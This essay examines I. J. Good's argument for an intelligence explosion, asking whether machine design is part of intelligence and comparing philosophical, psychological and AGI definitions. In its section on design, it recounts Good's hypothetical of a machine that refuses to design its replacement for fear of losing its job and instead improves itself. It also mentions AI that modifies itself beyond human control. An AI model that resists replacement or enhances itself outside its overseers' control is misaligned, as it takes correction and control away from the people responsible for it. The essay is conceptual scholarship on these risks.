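# Is Designing Machines Part of Intelligence? Definitions of General Intelligence and the Argument for Recursive Self-Improvement

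## Good's argument and the question it raises

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which are in turn better at building AI systems. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in machine intelligence that this process might cause. Both ideas go back to a short argument by the statistician I. J. Good, who held that a machine more intelligent than any person would also be better than any person at designing machines, so machine intelligence would soon far exceed human intelligence. Good counted designing machines as part of intelligence. Other people regard design as a separate ability, or as an achievement that takes tools, inherited knowledge and money as well as intelligence.

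Academics paid the argument little attention for decades. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) regretted that they had mostly left it to internet forums and popular books. That has changed, and ICML, one of the largest machine learning conferences, scheduled a workshop on recursive self-improvement for 2026. Many researchers still reject the idea of an intelligence explosion, according to *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026).

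### The argument of 1965

The argument appears in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which grew out of talks he gave in 1962 and 1963. Most of the paper is about how groups of neurons might store memories and meanings, and how an artificial neural network might do the same. The argument for an intelligence explosion takes up only a few lines near the start, but later writers quote little else. In *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, jefftk (2026) reports having previously seen the paper cited only for that paragraph.

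Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argues that, since "the design of machines is one of these intellectual activities", such a machine would be able to design better ones still. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

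If the machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and design is one, then it surpasses people at design by definition, and no experiment is needed to show it. The argument depends on the claim that design is an intellectual activity, and Good gives no reasons for it. He introduces it with "since", as something his readers will grant. An activity can require intellect without being purely intellectual, as surgery takes knowledge and judgement but also steady hands and an operating theatre. Most readers would probably still grant Good's claim, because engineering plainly requires thought.

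An explosion also requires machines to keep designing better machines. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that Good only implies this repetition. Chalmers makes it explicit. He argues that a machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design a machine more intelligent than any that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, then it can design one more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor, as long as each machine does what it is capable of doing. Whether a better designer can always produce a still better one is a further question, and Good does not address it in his 1965 paragraph.

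B. V. Bowden said on British television in August 1962 that nobody needed to build a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people can make human brains more easily by the usual method. Good replied that Bowden had overlooked the intelligence explosion. He agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be a waste of money, but he thought it fairly probable that spending twice as much would produce an ultraintelligent one. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

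### The remark of 1951

Good had written similarly about programming fourteen years earlier, in a review of D. R. Hartree's *Calculating Instruments and Machines*. The review appeared in the journal of the Royal Statistical Society, among the *Reviews of Statistical and Economic Books* (1951). Hartree had kept an open mind on whether machines would one day "think for themselves", which in the review means handling symbols in an unpredictable but useful way. Good answered that if future machines could do this, machines designed before 1948 presumably could too, given a suitable program and a supply of random numbers. He added that a machine would probably reach the threshold between being man's intellectual inferior and being his superior "if the machine could do its own programming".

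Good cited this review in 1965 in support of the explosion passage, although his claim in the review was the converse, and neither claim follows from the other. In 1965 he inferred skill in design from superiority at everything, whereas in 1951 he had treated skill at programming, one kind of design, as the mark of general superiority.

Recent experience makes the 1951 remark harder to apply. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, the company's AI model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase. It also reports that Claude is still much worse than skilled people at judging which goals to pursue, and it does not claim that Claude can design its own successor. This counts against Good if "programming" means writing code, but if it also means deciding what the program should do, Claude has not yet met his condition.

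### Three activities under one word

"Design" in this argument covers three activities: designing machines of any kind, designing intelligent machines, and improving oneself. All three appear in Good's essay *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published a few years before the 1965 paper. In the essay, machines design low-grade robots, which put people out of work. People also teach a machine its own construction and ask it to design a "far more economical and larger machine". A selfish machine might not wish to design its own replacement, so Good suggests letting it improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In the 1965 paper's version of this story, a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and Good answers that it could still "gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment".

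Competence at designing machines in general, designing an ultraintelligent machine, or improving oneself does not guarantee competence at the others. Machine design in the broad sense means working out how to build a device or program that does a job, and someone can do that very well for pumps or payroll software while knowing nothing about minds. Good thought that the designers of an ultraintelligent machine would need to understand more about the human brain, human thought, or both. Improving oneself may take hardly any design. A machine can add memory chips of a familiar type without inventing anything, and people get better at tennis without any theory of how their brains learn it.

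Good's middle claim is about designing machines in general, while the explosion depends on designing intelligent ones. His argument covers intelligent machines only because his definition of an ultraintelligent machine includes "all" intellectual activities. If designing intelligent machines is one of those activities, the ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at it too.

Writers today mostly use "recursive self-improvement" to mean more than a machine improving itself. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* applies the term both to an AI that improves its own files and to an AI that builds an entirely new system. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself, whether through better code and chip designs, better data, or many AI systems dividing up the work. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) allows that improvement can be recursive when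 AI agents, people, automated tests and computers work together, even if no single program rewrites its own code, but warns that a growing share of AI labour does not by itself demonstrate a sustained loop. Anthropic uses the term more narrowly, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and says "we are not there yet".

Under any of these usages, the improvement has to increase the capacity for further improvement, not just performance at tasks, a distinction that *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. A translation program that learns from every correction gets better at translating, but not at making translation programs. An explosion also requires speed. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) defines it as the compression of years of AI progress into months or less,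 so a self-improvement loop could exist but be too slow to count as an explosion.

### Three views of how design relates to intelligence

On the component view, the ability to design machines is part of what "intelligence" means. Steering is part of driving in the same way, so someone who cannot steer is a poor driver, however well she knows the road signs. Good's argument assumes the component view. Because the view is a claim about meaning, an experiment cannot refute it directly, but people can ask whether the word is worth using that way.

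On the separate-ability view, design is a distinct ability that may or may not vary with intelligence. For example, a brilliant barrister may be unable to invent a better mousetrap, while a neighbour who argues less well can. Chalmers allows for this when he lists ways the explosion argument could fail, one of which is that more intelligent systems "need not be better designers". Researchers can investigate the link by measuring design skill and other mental skills separately and seeing how closely they correlate.

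The effect view concerns success more than skill. On this view, a successful design results from intelligence together with other things, such as tools, inherited knowledge, experiments and money. Anthropic comes close to this position when it says that large-scale research progress in its own field is "mostly a function of tools and resources", because these determine how many experiments researchers can run and how soon they get the results. *The Singularity* (2012), a post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, makes a related distinction between intelligence and power, the capacity to act in the real world. A being could in principle be very intelligent and have very little power.

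The component view and the effect view are compatible, since working out a design might be part of intelligence even though a working machine also takes a factory. But designers seldom finish working out a design before they start to build. They try a version, watch it fail and revise it, so part of the thinking depends on the equipment. Good likewise expected to reach the right design philosophy for his own project by successive approximation, "using speculation, theory, and experiment". He thus includes experiment in his account of how people would build the first ultraintelligent machine, but does not mention it in his one-paragraph account of the later machines.

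### Better at everything, or higher on one scale

"More intelligent" is ambiguous too. It can mean better at every intellectual activity, or higher on a single scale that combines them. Suppose two systems take tests of reasoning, language and machine design. System A scores 9, 9 and 3, and system B scores 6, 6 and 6. If the scale is the average, A is more intelligent, with 7 to B's 6, even though it is worse at designing machines. If a more intelligent system has to be better at every activity, neither one qualifies.

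The single scale also depends on how much each test counts. If design makes up three-fifths of the total and the other two tests a fifth each, A's score falls to 5.4 while B's stays at 6, so B ranks higher. People who agree that design is part of intelligence can therefore still disagree about which system is more intelligent, because they give design different weights.

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine sets the stricter standard, superiority at everything. But when he explains how people might build one, he places machines on a single scale of intelligence. In his earlier essay, engineers build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a baby at many times the expense, and then, for a small further percentage, the "baby Newton and better". Good doesn't check whether each machine surpasses the last in every respect. Chalmers makes the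 single scale explicit. For simplicity, he assumes a measure that gives every system an intelligence value, but he acknowledges that some people deny there is any one property to measure.

Psychologists have a well-known candidate for such a scale in people, called the general factor, or g. People who do well on a vocabulary test also tend to do well on number puzzles and tests of spatial reasoning, and g is the statistical factor that captures how far scores on different mental tests rise and fall together. Chalmers reports that many intelligence researchers think g lies at the core of cognitive ability, but the statistician Cosma Shalizi regards it as a statistical artifact.

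Even if g were well established, it would not settle which of the three views is right. Two abilities can be correlated and still be distinct, as height and weight are. Also, g describes people, and Chalmers notes that correlations between general intelligence and other capacities in humans need not hold in artificial systems. A pocket calculator, for example, beats nearly everyone at long division but can do nothing except arithmetic, a combination that a psychologist would not expect from studying people.

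### Why recursive self-improvement depends on the answer

Recursive self-improvement requires the ability to design intelligent systems. On the component view, combined with Good's strict standard, anyone who accepts that a machine is ultraintelligent must also accept that it has this ability. They can still doubt that such a machine will exist. A machine that outdid everyone at law, physics and poetry but designed machines badly would not meet the definition, so Good's argument would not apply to it.

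If designing machines is an ability separate from intelligence, we have to discover whether greater intelligence brings greater design ability. The argument for an intelligence explosion then needs a further premise, such as Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the claim that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Without such a link, a very intelligent machine might not start a cycle of machines designing better machines. Chalmers also grants that a system far below human level overall could in principle start the process, if it had the capacity to improve itself or to design better systems.

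If the effect view is right, the speed of the loop also depends on what surrounds the machine. GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a summary from an AI governance research organisation, identifies two sources of friction, diminishing returns to research labour and tasks that resist automation. GovAI thinks the loop could still overcome them, based on what it calls preliminary evidence. Part of its reasoning is that only thousands of people now do frontier AI research, and copies of an AI system running in parallel could add the equivalent of millions more. Copying alone could therefore speed up AI progress for a time, even if no single system became more intelligent.

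## What definitions of intelligence say about designing machines

Good assumed that designing machines is an intellectual activity. Few people who have defined intelligence discuss this directly. Some explicitly include design or self-improvement in their definitions. Others define intelligence as success across a wide range of tasks, so design matters to the extent that it is one of those tasks. Psychologists mostly list mental abilities such as reasoning and memory, and usually leave out design.

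### Definitions that name design

The philosopher Henri Bergson came close to equating intelligence with design. In *Creative Evolution* (1907) he defined intelligence, in what he took to be its original form, as "the faculty of manufacturing artificial objects, especially tools to make tools", and of varying them indefinitely. He thought people would call their species *Homo faber*, man the maker, instead of *Homo sapiens* if they could set aside their pride.

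Bergson was contrasting intelligence with instinct. An insect has tools too, but they are parts of its body, and it is born knowing how to use them. They work superbly, but each serves only one purpose. An artificial tool is clumsy and takes effort to make, but people can give it any shape and use it for anything. Bergson ranked animals by the same standard. He put apes and elephants, which sometimes use tools, just below humans, and the fox, which can recognize a trap, a little lower.

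His main evidence came from prehistory, where scholars dated the appearance of humans from the first weapons and tools. When they disagreed about whether pieces of flint were hatchets or accidents, nobody doubted that real hatchets would be a sign of intelligence. This supports the claim that toolmaking takes intelligence, but not the stronger claim that intelligence is toolmaking. Flint also lasts for hundreds of thousands of years while conversation leaves no trace, so toolmaking would dominate the record even if early humans did most of their thinking about each other.

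Bergson also described a feedback loop in which a new tool changes its maker by giving them new things to do and creating new needs, which lead to further tools. He thought the full advantage of intelligence over instinct appears only late, when intelligence "proceeds to construct constructive machinery". That is close to Good's machines that design machines, except that Bergson's loop depends on changes in people, and he remarked that people take longer to change themselves than to change their tools. He also warned that intelligence does not lend itself to rigid definition, and he later gave it a broader function, which was to find a way out of a difficulty in any circumstances, whether or not that involves making a tool.

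Nigel Cross, a professor of design at the Open University, argued in a 1989 lecture, now a chapter of *Designerly Ways of Knowing*, that design ability is a form of intelligence in its own right. He used "design" to mean working out what any new artefact should be like, whether a teacup, a town or an engine. He built on the psychologist Howard Gardner's proposal that people have several fairly independent intelligences: linguistic, logical-mathematical, spatial, musical, bodily-kinaesthetic and personal. Gardner classed much of practical problem-solving, including engineering, as bodily-kinaesthetic intelligence, and Cross thought it odd to group inventors with dancers and actors.

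Gardner had set out criteria for recognising an intelligence, and Cross tried design against seven of them:

- Brain damage can destroy or spare the ability on its own. Cross cited studies that place geometric reasoning and visuo-spatial thinking in particular parts of the brain.
- Some people have the ability to an exceptional degree without being exceptional otherwise. Cross pointed to "naive" designers, ordinary people who shape their own surroundings with great skill.
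- The ability has a core operation. In design this might be turning a client's brief into possible solutions.
- It develops in recognisable stages, from novice to expert. Cross saw clear differences between novices and experts but said that researchers had yet to work out the stages.
- It has an evolutionary history. Some animals build shelters and use tools.
- It has a system of symbols. Designers have sketches, drawings and models.
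- Psychological experiments support it. Cross had only a few to cite.

Cross concluded that the case was "not proven", though he found the idea productive. The evidence from brain damage is weaker than he allowed. Gardner already counted visuo-spatial thinking as spatial intelligence, so an injury that impairs it does not isolate design as a separate ability. Three years later, in *Design Ability* (1992), Cross was more confident, calling the ability to design "a part of human intelligence" and saying that animals do not design. This is hard to reconcile with his earlier appeal to animal builders, unless a nest is a forerunner of design rather than an example of it.

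Cross's conclusion that design is a form of intelligence supports the separate-ability view at least as well as the component view, if "intelligence" is used in Gardner's sense. Gardner's intelligences are relatively independent of one another, so Good could not use Cross's conclusion to infer skill in design from high intelligence of other kinds.

Some recent definitions of advanced AI include self-improvement, which is a narrower ability than designing machines. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) divides artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the range of abilities a person has, into three levels. At the second level, systems can replace people in solving many tasks, but people still have to help create them. At the third and highest, a system given even a vague goal can "fully self-evolve without any human intervention". On this scale, a system could do a great deal of human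 work without being able to improve itself unaided.

A US Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, includes a similar condition in its definition of artificial superintelligence. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the bill in September 2025, and it would require developers of the largest AI systems to submit them for government testing. To count as superintelligence, a system must have three characteristics or be easy to modify so that it has them all. It can operate autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives, match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks, and potentially "independently modify or enhance its own functions" in ways that could plausibly escape human control. The bill's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed it as proposed but not enacted, based on a copy collected in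 February 2026.

The bill lists self-modification separately from human-level cognition. If its drafters had thought that human-level cognition guaranteed self-modification, they would not have needed the extra clause, except perhaps to add the point about human control. The definition covers only a system's changes to itself. The ability to automatically develop other AI systems appears elsewhere in the bill, among the capabilities the testing programme would report on.

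Another proposal omits the clause. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported that Senator Sanders announced legislation in September 2026 that would permanently ban superintelligence. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Under that definition, a system could be superintelligent even if it could not improve itself.

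### Definitions by success at many tasks

The most general definition of this kind is a formula. The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter set out in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) to define intelligence in a way that would apply to any possible agent, human or not. In words, their definition is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment here is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and rewards, such as a maze, a card game or a stock market. The formula is:

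Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

Here π is the agent and Υ(π) is its universal intelligence. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes the environment. The agent's intelligence is the sum, over all environments, of its expected reward multiplied by 2 to the power of minus K(μ). Simple environments have short descriptions, so they get the most weight.

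The weights fall quickly as descriptions get longer. If one environment takes 100 bits to describe and another takes 120, the second gets 2^(−20) of the first one's weight, or about a millionth. Going from total failure to perfect success in the second environment raises an agent's score only as much as improving its reward by about a millionth in the first. But there can be many more long descriptions than short ones, since each extra bit doubles the number of possible strings. About a million 120-bit environments would together match the weight of the 100-bit one. The weights of all environments add up to a finite total, however, so beyond some length all the remaining environments together count for very little.

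Some environments reward design, although the formula does not mention it. An agent might earn its reward by building a pump that works, or by building a second agent to collect the reward for it. To do as well as possible across all environments, an agent would have to design machines wherever doing so increased its reward.

It is hard to say how much this adds to its score. A realistic workshop, with its materials and physical laws, probably takes far more bits to describe than noughts and crosses, which would make its weight tiny. But a short description can produce a rich world. In Conway's Game of Life, cells in a grid switch on and off according to a short rule, and people have built working computers inside it. An environment that rewards construction in such a grid could carry much more weight than a realistic workshop.

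Nobody can settle the matter by calculating the sum, because a computer can get closer to the true value with more time but cannot calculate it exactly. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and add that this makes it hard to turn into a practical test.

Critics have also questioned the weights. Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis consistent with the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments but rejects this appeal to simplicity. Different weights could make the ability to build machines count for much more, or for less, in the measure of intelligence.

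Self-improvement fits the formula less well than design does. In the formula, the agent and its environment are separate, so the agent can build things in the environment, but the environment cannot change the agent's program. An agent can therefore score higher by building a clever successor that brings in reward, but not by rewriting itself.

Economic definitions of intelligence measure performance across the world's jobs, whereas Legg and Hutter measure it across environments. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Companies pay people to design engines, chips and software, so that work includes designing machines. But "most" allows exceptions, and frontier AI researchers are a tiny fraction of the world's workforce. A system could therefore outperform humans at nearly every job, measured by hours or wages,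 and still be a poor AI researcher.

Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI", which *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) describes as a first step towards measuring progress, rates systems on two scales, performance and generality. The performance levels, as summarised in *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024), run from 0, for no AI, to 5, for a system that outperforms every human. Level 4 requires performance at or above the 99th percentile of skilled adults. The chess computer Deep Blue and the Go program AlphaGo reached level 4, but only as narrow systems.

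Design is treated here as one of many tasks that a general system might do. The levels also take some account of learning new skills, so a general system that could not yet design machines might be able to learn how. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* shifts the emphasis from levels of performance to a "Cognitive Taxonomy", a classification of the aspects of human cognition that an AGI should be able to match. Psychologists have been making such classifications for more than a century.

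### Definitions by mental abilities

Linda Gottfredson's 1997 statement of mainstream views on intelligence, which 52 researchers signed, describes it as a "very general mental capability". It involves, "among other things", reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. An engineer uses all of these, and so does a barrister preparing a case. Gottfredson does not mention designing or making things, but she does not exclude design either, because "among other things" leaves her list open.

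The Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, or CHC, is a more detailed classification of human mental abilities. Psychologists developed it by giving people many different tests and using factor analysis, a statistical method that groups tests on which the same people tend to do well. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) outlines a version by the psychologist Kevin McGrew. It has the general factor, g, at the top, 16 broad abilities below that, and more than 80 narrow abilities at the bottom. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning, visual processing, short-term memory, reaction time and smell, but not design.

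That omission is weaker evidence for the separate-ability view than it looks. Factor analysis can only find abilities that somebody has tested, and design is hard to test. Mental tests usually take minutes and have right answers, while a design project may take months, and Cross notes that its problems are ill-defined and seldom have a single correct solution. Psychologists might therefore have missed a separate design ability. Or design may need no entry of its own because it combines reasoning, visual processing and specialised knowledge, all of which are in the model.

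*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, including McGrew, 2025) applies the CHC model to machines. It defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten domains, each worth 10% of a total score, and a system that scores 100% counts as AGI. The paper gives results for OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025).

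| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | 27% | 57% |

None of the ten domains is design, and the narrower abilities within them don't include engineering or programming. The closest are planning, which is part of reasoning, and "alternative solution fluency", the ability to think quickly of several solutions to a practical problem. "Design recall" is also listed, but it tests memory for visual patterns. Hendrycks and colleagues explain that they measure cognitive abilities, not "specialized economically valuable know-how". Their standard is also a single educated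 adult, not the combined abilities of educated adults. Most educated adults cannot design a gearbox, let alone an AI system, so a machine could score 100% without being able to design either.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits this approach with fixing its domains in advance, so that nobody can later pass a system on a favourable subset. But the paper points out that the definition leaves out autonomous agency and does not specify whether performing when prompted is enough. A person would then have to start each round of a self-improvement loop, even if the machine had a perfect score.

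François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) treats skill at design as a product of intelligence. It defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account what the system knew at the start, how much experience it has had, and how far the tasks differ from that experience. Skill itself is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". If two apprentices start with the same knowledge, and one learns to design reliable pumps after studying 50 examples while the other needs 5,000, they end up equally skilled. By Chollet's measure, the first is more intelligent, at least in pump design.

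On this account, machine design is one skill among many, and a system can be intelligent without already having it. Learning it quickly does count toward intelligence, as long as machine design is within the chosen scope of tasks. This is close to the effect view, because design skill results from intelligence together with prior knowledge and experience. A system that had absorbed every engineering textbook might design machines very well and still get little credit for intelligence.

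*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, praises Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, but one of its speakers doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to this. Efficient learning could be one sign of intelligence among several, and the ability to invent a good machine could be another.

The table below compares the definitions. Its last column gives the answer for a system that does well at everything except designing machines.

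| Source | What intelligence or advanced AI is | Place of machine design | Could a system qualify without it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Creative Evolution* | Making artificial objects, especially tools to make tools | Named | No |
| *Designerly Ways of Knowing* | Several separate intelligences, possibly including design | Named | Yes, through the others |
| *How Far Are We From AGI*, top level | AI that can evolve without people | Named, as self-improvement | No |
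| *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* | Autonomy, human-level cognition and potential self-modification | Named, as self-modification | Only if it could still modify itself |
| Sanders and Casar | Human-level cognition across a broad range, or the ability to disempower humanity | Implied at most | Yes |
| *Universal Intelligence* | Reward across all computable environments | Implied | Yes, with a lower score |
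| OpenAI's Charter | Outperforming humans at most economically valuable work | Implied | Yes, if the exception is small enough |
| "Levels of AGI" | Performance combined with generality | Implied | Probably, if its range is wide enough |
| Gottfredson's statement | A very general mental capability | Left out | Yes |
| CHC model | A general factor with broad and narrow abilities below it | Left out | Yes |
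| Hendrycks and colleagues | The cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult | Left out | Yes, even with 100% |
| *On the Measure of Intelligence* | Efficiency in acquiring skills | A product of intelligence | Yes, if it learns efficiently |

### Would a person who cannot engineer lack intelligence?

Counting definitions does not show which one is best, so it helps to test the component view on cases as well. A historian might read nine languages and argue brilliantly but be unable to design even a simple machine. Hardly anyone would say that she lacks intelligence, yet she would lack it if designing machines were a necessary part of it.

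A defender of the component view can answer that an ability can be part of intelligence without being necessary for it. Memory is part of intelligence on most accounts, but an absent-minded physicist is still intelligent because her other strengths make up for her poor memory. Similarly, the historian's weakness in engineering might make her a little less intelligent, but she would still be intelligent. This answer defends the component view but makes it much less useful to Good, because a highly intelligent machine could then be bad at designing machines.

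Cross would question the example, because he holds that everybody has some design ability. His evidence is that people choose combinations of clothes and arrange their furniture, and that schoolchildren of all ages produce competent design work. The historian may therefore have more design ability than she thinks. But designing a gearbox is much more demanding than arranging a living room, and the explosion argument depends on the more demanding kind of design.

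A better reply is that "general" intelligence requires the capacity to learn design, not current skill in it. The historian cannot engineer because she spent her twenties in archives, and with different training she might have become an engineer. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) quotes the psychologist H. Woodrow's description of intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". An experiment by Bryan Lawson, reported by Cross, gives this idea some support. Lawson set architects and scientists the same kind of problem. Postgraduate scientists tried to understand the problem first, while postgraduate architects went straight to proposing solutions. First-year students in the two fields showed no clear difference, so the architects had apparently learned their approach during training.

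The experiment shows that people learn a style of working, but not that every intelligent person could learn to design well. Suppose the historian studied engineering for years, with good teachers, and made no progress. Most people would still call her intelligent, though they might agree that her intelligence was less general than they had thought. The component view is therefore more plausible as a claim about general intelligence than about every kind of intelligence.

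### Would a system that can only engineer have intelligence?

The opposite case is a system that designs turbines, bridges and computer chips better than any human team but cannot do anything else, such as follow a story, comfort a child or explain a joke.

Most of the definitions would give little credit to a system that could only design machines. "Levels of AGI" would class it as a narrow system, like Deep Blue. Under Legg and Hutter's formula, it would earn reward only in environments that reward design. On the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, it would score 30%, about the same as GPT-4, if it had full marks for mathematics, reasoning and visual processing and zero for everything else. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, thinks even partial credit can mislead. A system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage still gets 9 points out of 100 for speed, and he asks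 whether anything that cannot retain new information is generally intelligent.

Chollet's definition gives a different reason for doubt. *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), which adopts that definition, notes that an agent is not particularly intelligent simply because it can carry out a complex skill. Honeybees build very regular combs, but people do not usually credit them with much intelligence, because they seem to be born with the method. Bergson would agree about the combs, but he called the new arrangements that bees invented when they had to build in the open air "really intelligent". By his definition, the engineering system would be intelligent if it could keep varying what it made, but not if it only ever made the same turbine.

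The best reply for the component view is that nothing could engineer well without being able to do other things too. Design usually lacks the fixed rules and clear way to win that chess has. Cross describes clients who give vague instructions and discover what they want only when a designer shows them a possible solution. The designer must also think about cost, law, appearance and how people will use the thing. Anything that could handle all of this for any machine would understand a good deal about people and the world, so calling it "only" an engineer would be misleading.

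This reply works for an engineer who takes a job from the first conversation to the finished drawings. It works less well when someone else supplies an exact specification and an automatic test of success, because a system could then search for good designs without knowing what anyone wants them for. The two kinds of work are already somewhat separate in Claude, which is better at writing code than at choosing goals. A system that designed well only from exact specifications could help a lot in building better AI without being generally intelligent.

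If general intelligence requires only the capacity to learn design, a machine might meet that requirement on the day its makers switch it on and still be unable to design anything. Cross observes that students learn design mostly by working on projects and take years to progress from crude to sophisticated work. A machine might make the same progress in an afternoon or only after thousands of failed prototypes.

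## How the definition changes the argument for an intelligence explosion

Good's argument needs different premises on each view of how design relates to intelligence, so critics have to attack it in different places.

### When design is part of intelligence

On the component view, the argument runs as follows:

1. People will build an ultraintelligent machine, which far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity.
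2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. Therefore the ultraintelligent machine will far surpass every person at designing machines.
4. A machine that far surpasses every person at designing machines can design a machine better than itself.
5. The better machine can do the same in turn, and so on, until machines have left human intelligence far behind.

Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2 by logic alone.

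But the definition makes line 1 harder to establish, because a machine could fall short on any of the abilities it includes. Showing that an ultraintelligent machine is coming requires showing, among other things, that people will build a machine that is better at design than they are. Good's argument cannot establish this, because it assumes such a machine from the start.

In a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers recounts a parallel argument about teaching from a teacher in the audience at Berkeley. A superteacher is someone we teach to surpass all existing teachers at every teaching activity. Teaching teachers is a teaching activity, so a superteacher could teach even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. The step about teaching teachers is true by definition, just as Good's step about design is, yet hardly anyone expects a teaching explosion.

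Chalmers suggests three reasons: nobody knows whether we can train a superteacher, a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better, and the capacity of the human brain may limit what any teacher can achieve. He adds that a defender of Good can say that designing AI differs from teaching in these respects. That may be right, but showing it requires evidence about AI.

The definition also leaves open how much better each new machine would be. If successive machines score 130, 135, 137.5 and so on, with each gain half the last, every machine surpasses its predecessor but none reaches 140. A defender of Good needs an argument beyond the definition to rule out such diminishing returns.

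### When better design has to follow from intelligence

Someone who holds the separate-ability view needs a different opening to the argument:

1. People will build a machine more intelligent than any person.
2. Greater intelligence brings greater ability to design intelligent machines.
3. Therefore the machine will be better than any person at designing intelligent machines.

The rest of the argument is the same. People might build the machine in line 1 sooner than Good's, because it doesn't have to design anything to qualify. But the argument now relies on line 2, which needs evidence.

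On the effect view, the argument also needs the premise that the machine will have whatever else successful design requires. The Conscious Entities blog post *It's not Intelligence* (2016) questions whether inventiveness is a single capacity, or a capacity at all, because so much depends on what an inventor already knows. Darwin and Wallace both thought of natural selection after encountering earlier theories of evolution, studying tropical wildlife and reading Malthus. Nobody could devise a brilliant new computer chip without knowing how the old chips worked. The technology also has to be available, and the post gives the example of Hero of Alexandria, who could design a steam engine in antiquity. A machine could probably acquire the knowledge by reading, but it would still need access to a chip factory.

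Chalmers gives the most careful version of the argument in which the ability to design machines has to follow from intelligence. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI, that AI will lead to AI+, and that AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something prevents intelligent systems from using their capacities, such as a war, a shortage of resources or a decision to stop.

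He needs the proportionality thesis for the step from AI+ to AI++. He calls the first AI+ system AI₁ and its creator AI₀, and writes δ for the difference in intelligence between them. Each later machine has to exceed its creator by at least δ. To guarantee this, he assumes that increases in intelligence "always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems". In 2012 he stated the thesis more exactly, saying that among systems of a certain class, an increase of δ in intelligence yields an increase of δ in the intelligence of the systems they can design.

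For example, suppose people have an intelligence of 100 and build a machine with 110, so δ is 10. The thesis then implies that the best machine this one can design is at least 10 points more intelligent than the best people can design. People can design a machine with 110, so their machine can design one with at least 120. That machine can design one with at least 130, and the series continues for as long as the thesis holds. If the thesis is false, the machine with 110 might not be able to design anything above 105, and the series would end.

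Chalmers calls this thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument. He doubts that it holds for all possible systems, so he offers a weaker version, in which it need only hold for machines of some particular type, and only for enough generations to reach superintelligence, perhaps a hundred. This protects the argument from counterexamples such as a brilliant machine that cannot design, since that machine could be of the wrong type. But the weaker version also requires that people can build a machine of the right type, and that each machine of that type can produce another. A machine that was good at design but could build only excellent machine lawyers would fail the second requirement, because the lawyers could not design successors.

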